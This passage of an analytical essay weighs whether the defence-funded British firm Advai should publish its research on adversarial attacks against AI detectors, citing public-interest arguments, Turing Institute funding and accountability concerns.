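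Other defence-funded work has been published. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which covers testing, attacks and defences, carries a notice that the Ministry of Defence sponsored part of the research. Its publication shows that ministry funding doesn't automatically make research on attacks secret, though a survey of existing work is less sensitive than a new attack.

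### What Advai could publish

Advai has good reasons for secrecy besides the military ones. A criminal could use a published attack on a face-verification system before the supplier fixed it. Advai also sells access to its library, so publishing all of it would give away much of what the small company has to offer. Its clients may also insist on confidentiality, because few would want the public to know how their products fail.

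These reasons apply mainly to working attacks and to results that identify a customer, and much useful research contains neither. In 2024, the Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* invited proposals for AI security research in a programme that worked closely with government agencies. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and allowed researchers to spend some of this on open-access publication. It also encouraged them to report dead ends, because academics normally leave their failures unpublished.

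One of the institute's questions was whether compressing a model to fit a small device makes it easier to attack. The existing evidence was mixed. The answer matters for drones, which may carry compressed detectors. Advai could help answer the question without printing any patterns, by comparing the same open models before and after compression and publishing the average change in accuracy under a standard attack.

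Government researchers also publish work on attacks. Xander Davies and Robert Kirk co-wrote both AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 and a study with Zou and colleagues that tested agents with real attacks and released a benchmark. Military camouflage differs because the ministry may want to use the weakness itself, but AISI also handles information that could help attackers.

Secrecy is a disadvantage for Advai as well as for other researchers, because outsiders cannot find flaws in its unpublished methods. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety methods need to survive years of scrutiny as well as expert review. Their example is Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any flat map), which passed peer review and went unchallenged for years until somebody found a flaw. Tramèr and colleagues could break 13 defences against adversarial attacks because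 the inventors had published them. Readers can see the gap in Advai's test of JPEG compression only because the company described the test.

### Advice and skills

A company can improve safety without publishing research by helping its customers make better decisions. Dstl might reject a detector after Advai's attacks show that it is fragile, or an official might learn to ask a supplier which attacks its tests included. Advai has also trained people directly, as an examiner at the Army's 2024 cyber competition. Participants who have made a detector fail are probably less likely to trust a supplier's high accuracy score.

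DASA states that Advai's work has influenced national policy and helped to raise political awareness of AI safety, but doesn't name a policy that changed. The claim about awareness is easier to accept because Advai has demonstrated its technology to senior ministers, although people can be impressed by a demonstration without learning when an attack would work in practice.

Sully argues more broadly in the same case study that most leading AI research now happens "behind closed doors" in private companies, and that Britain needs companies able to assess the results. A country that relied entirely on foreign developers to test their own models would have little basis for disagreeing with them. Advai can help meet this need without publishing, provided that it shares its methods with the government. But its own research is also private, so outside researchers have as much trouble learning from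 Advai as Sully says they have learning from AI developers.

In *Britain's military AI revolution*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the secrecy of British military AI and its reliance on private contractors. Dstl's scientists can examine Advai's methods in private, which gives the government some protection against bad advice. But Parliament and the public have to take the quality of that advice on trust, unless the ministry publishes some of the results.
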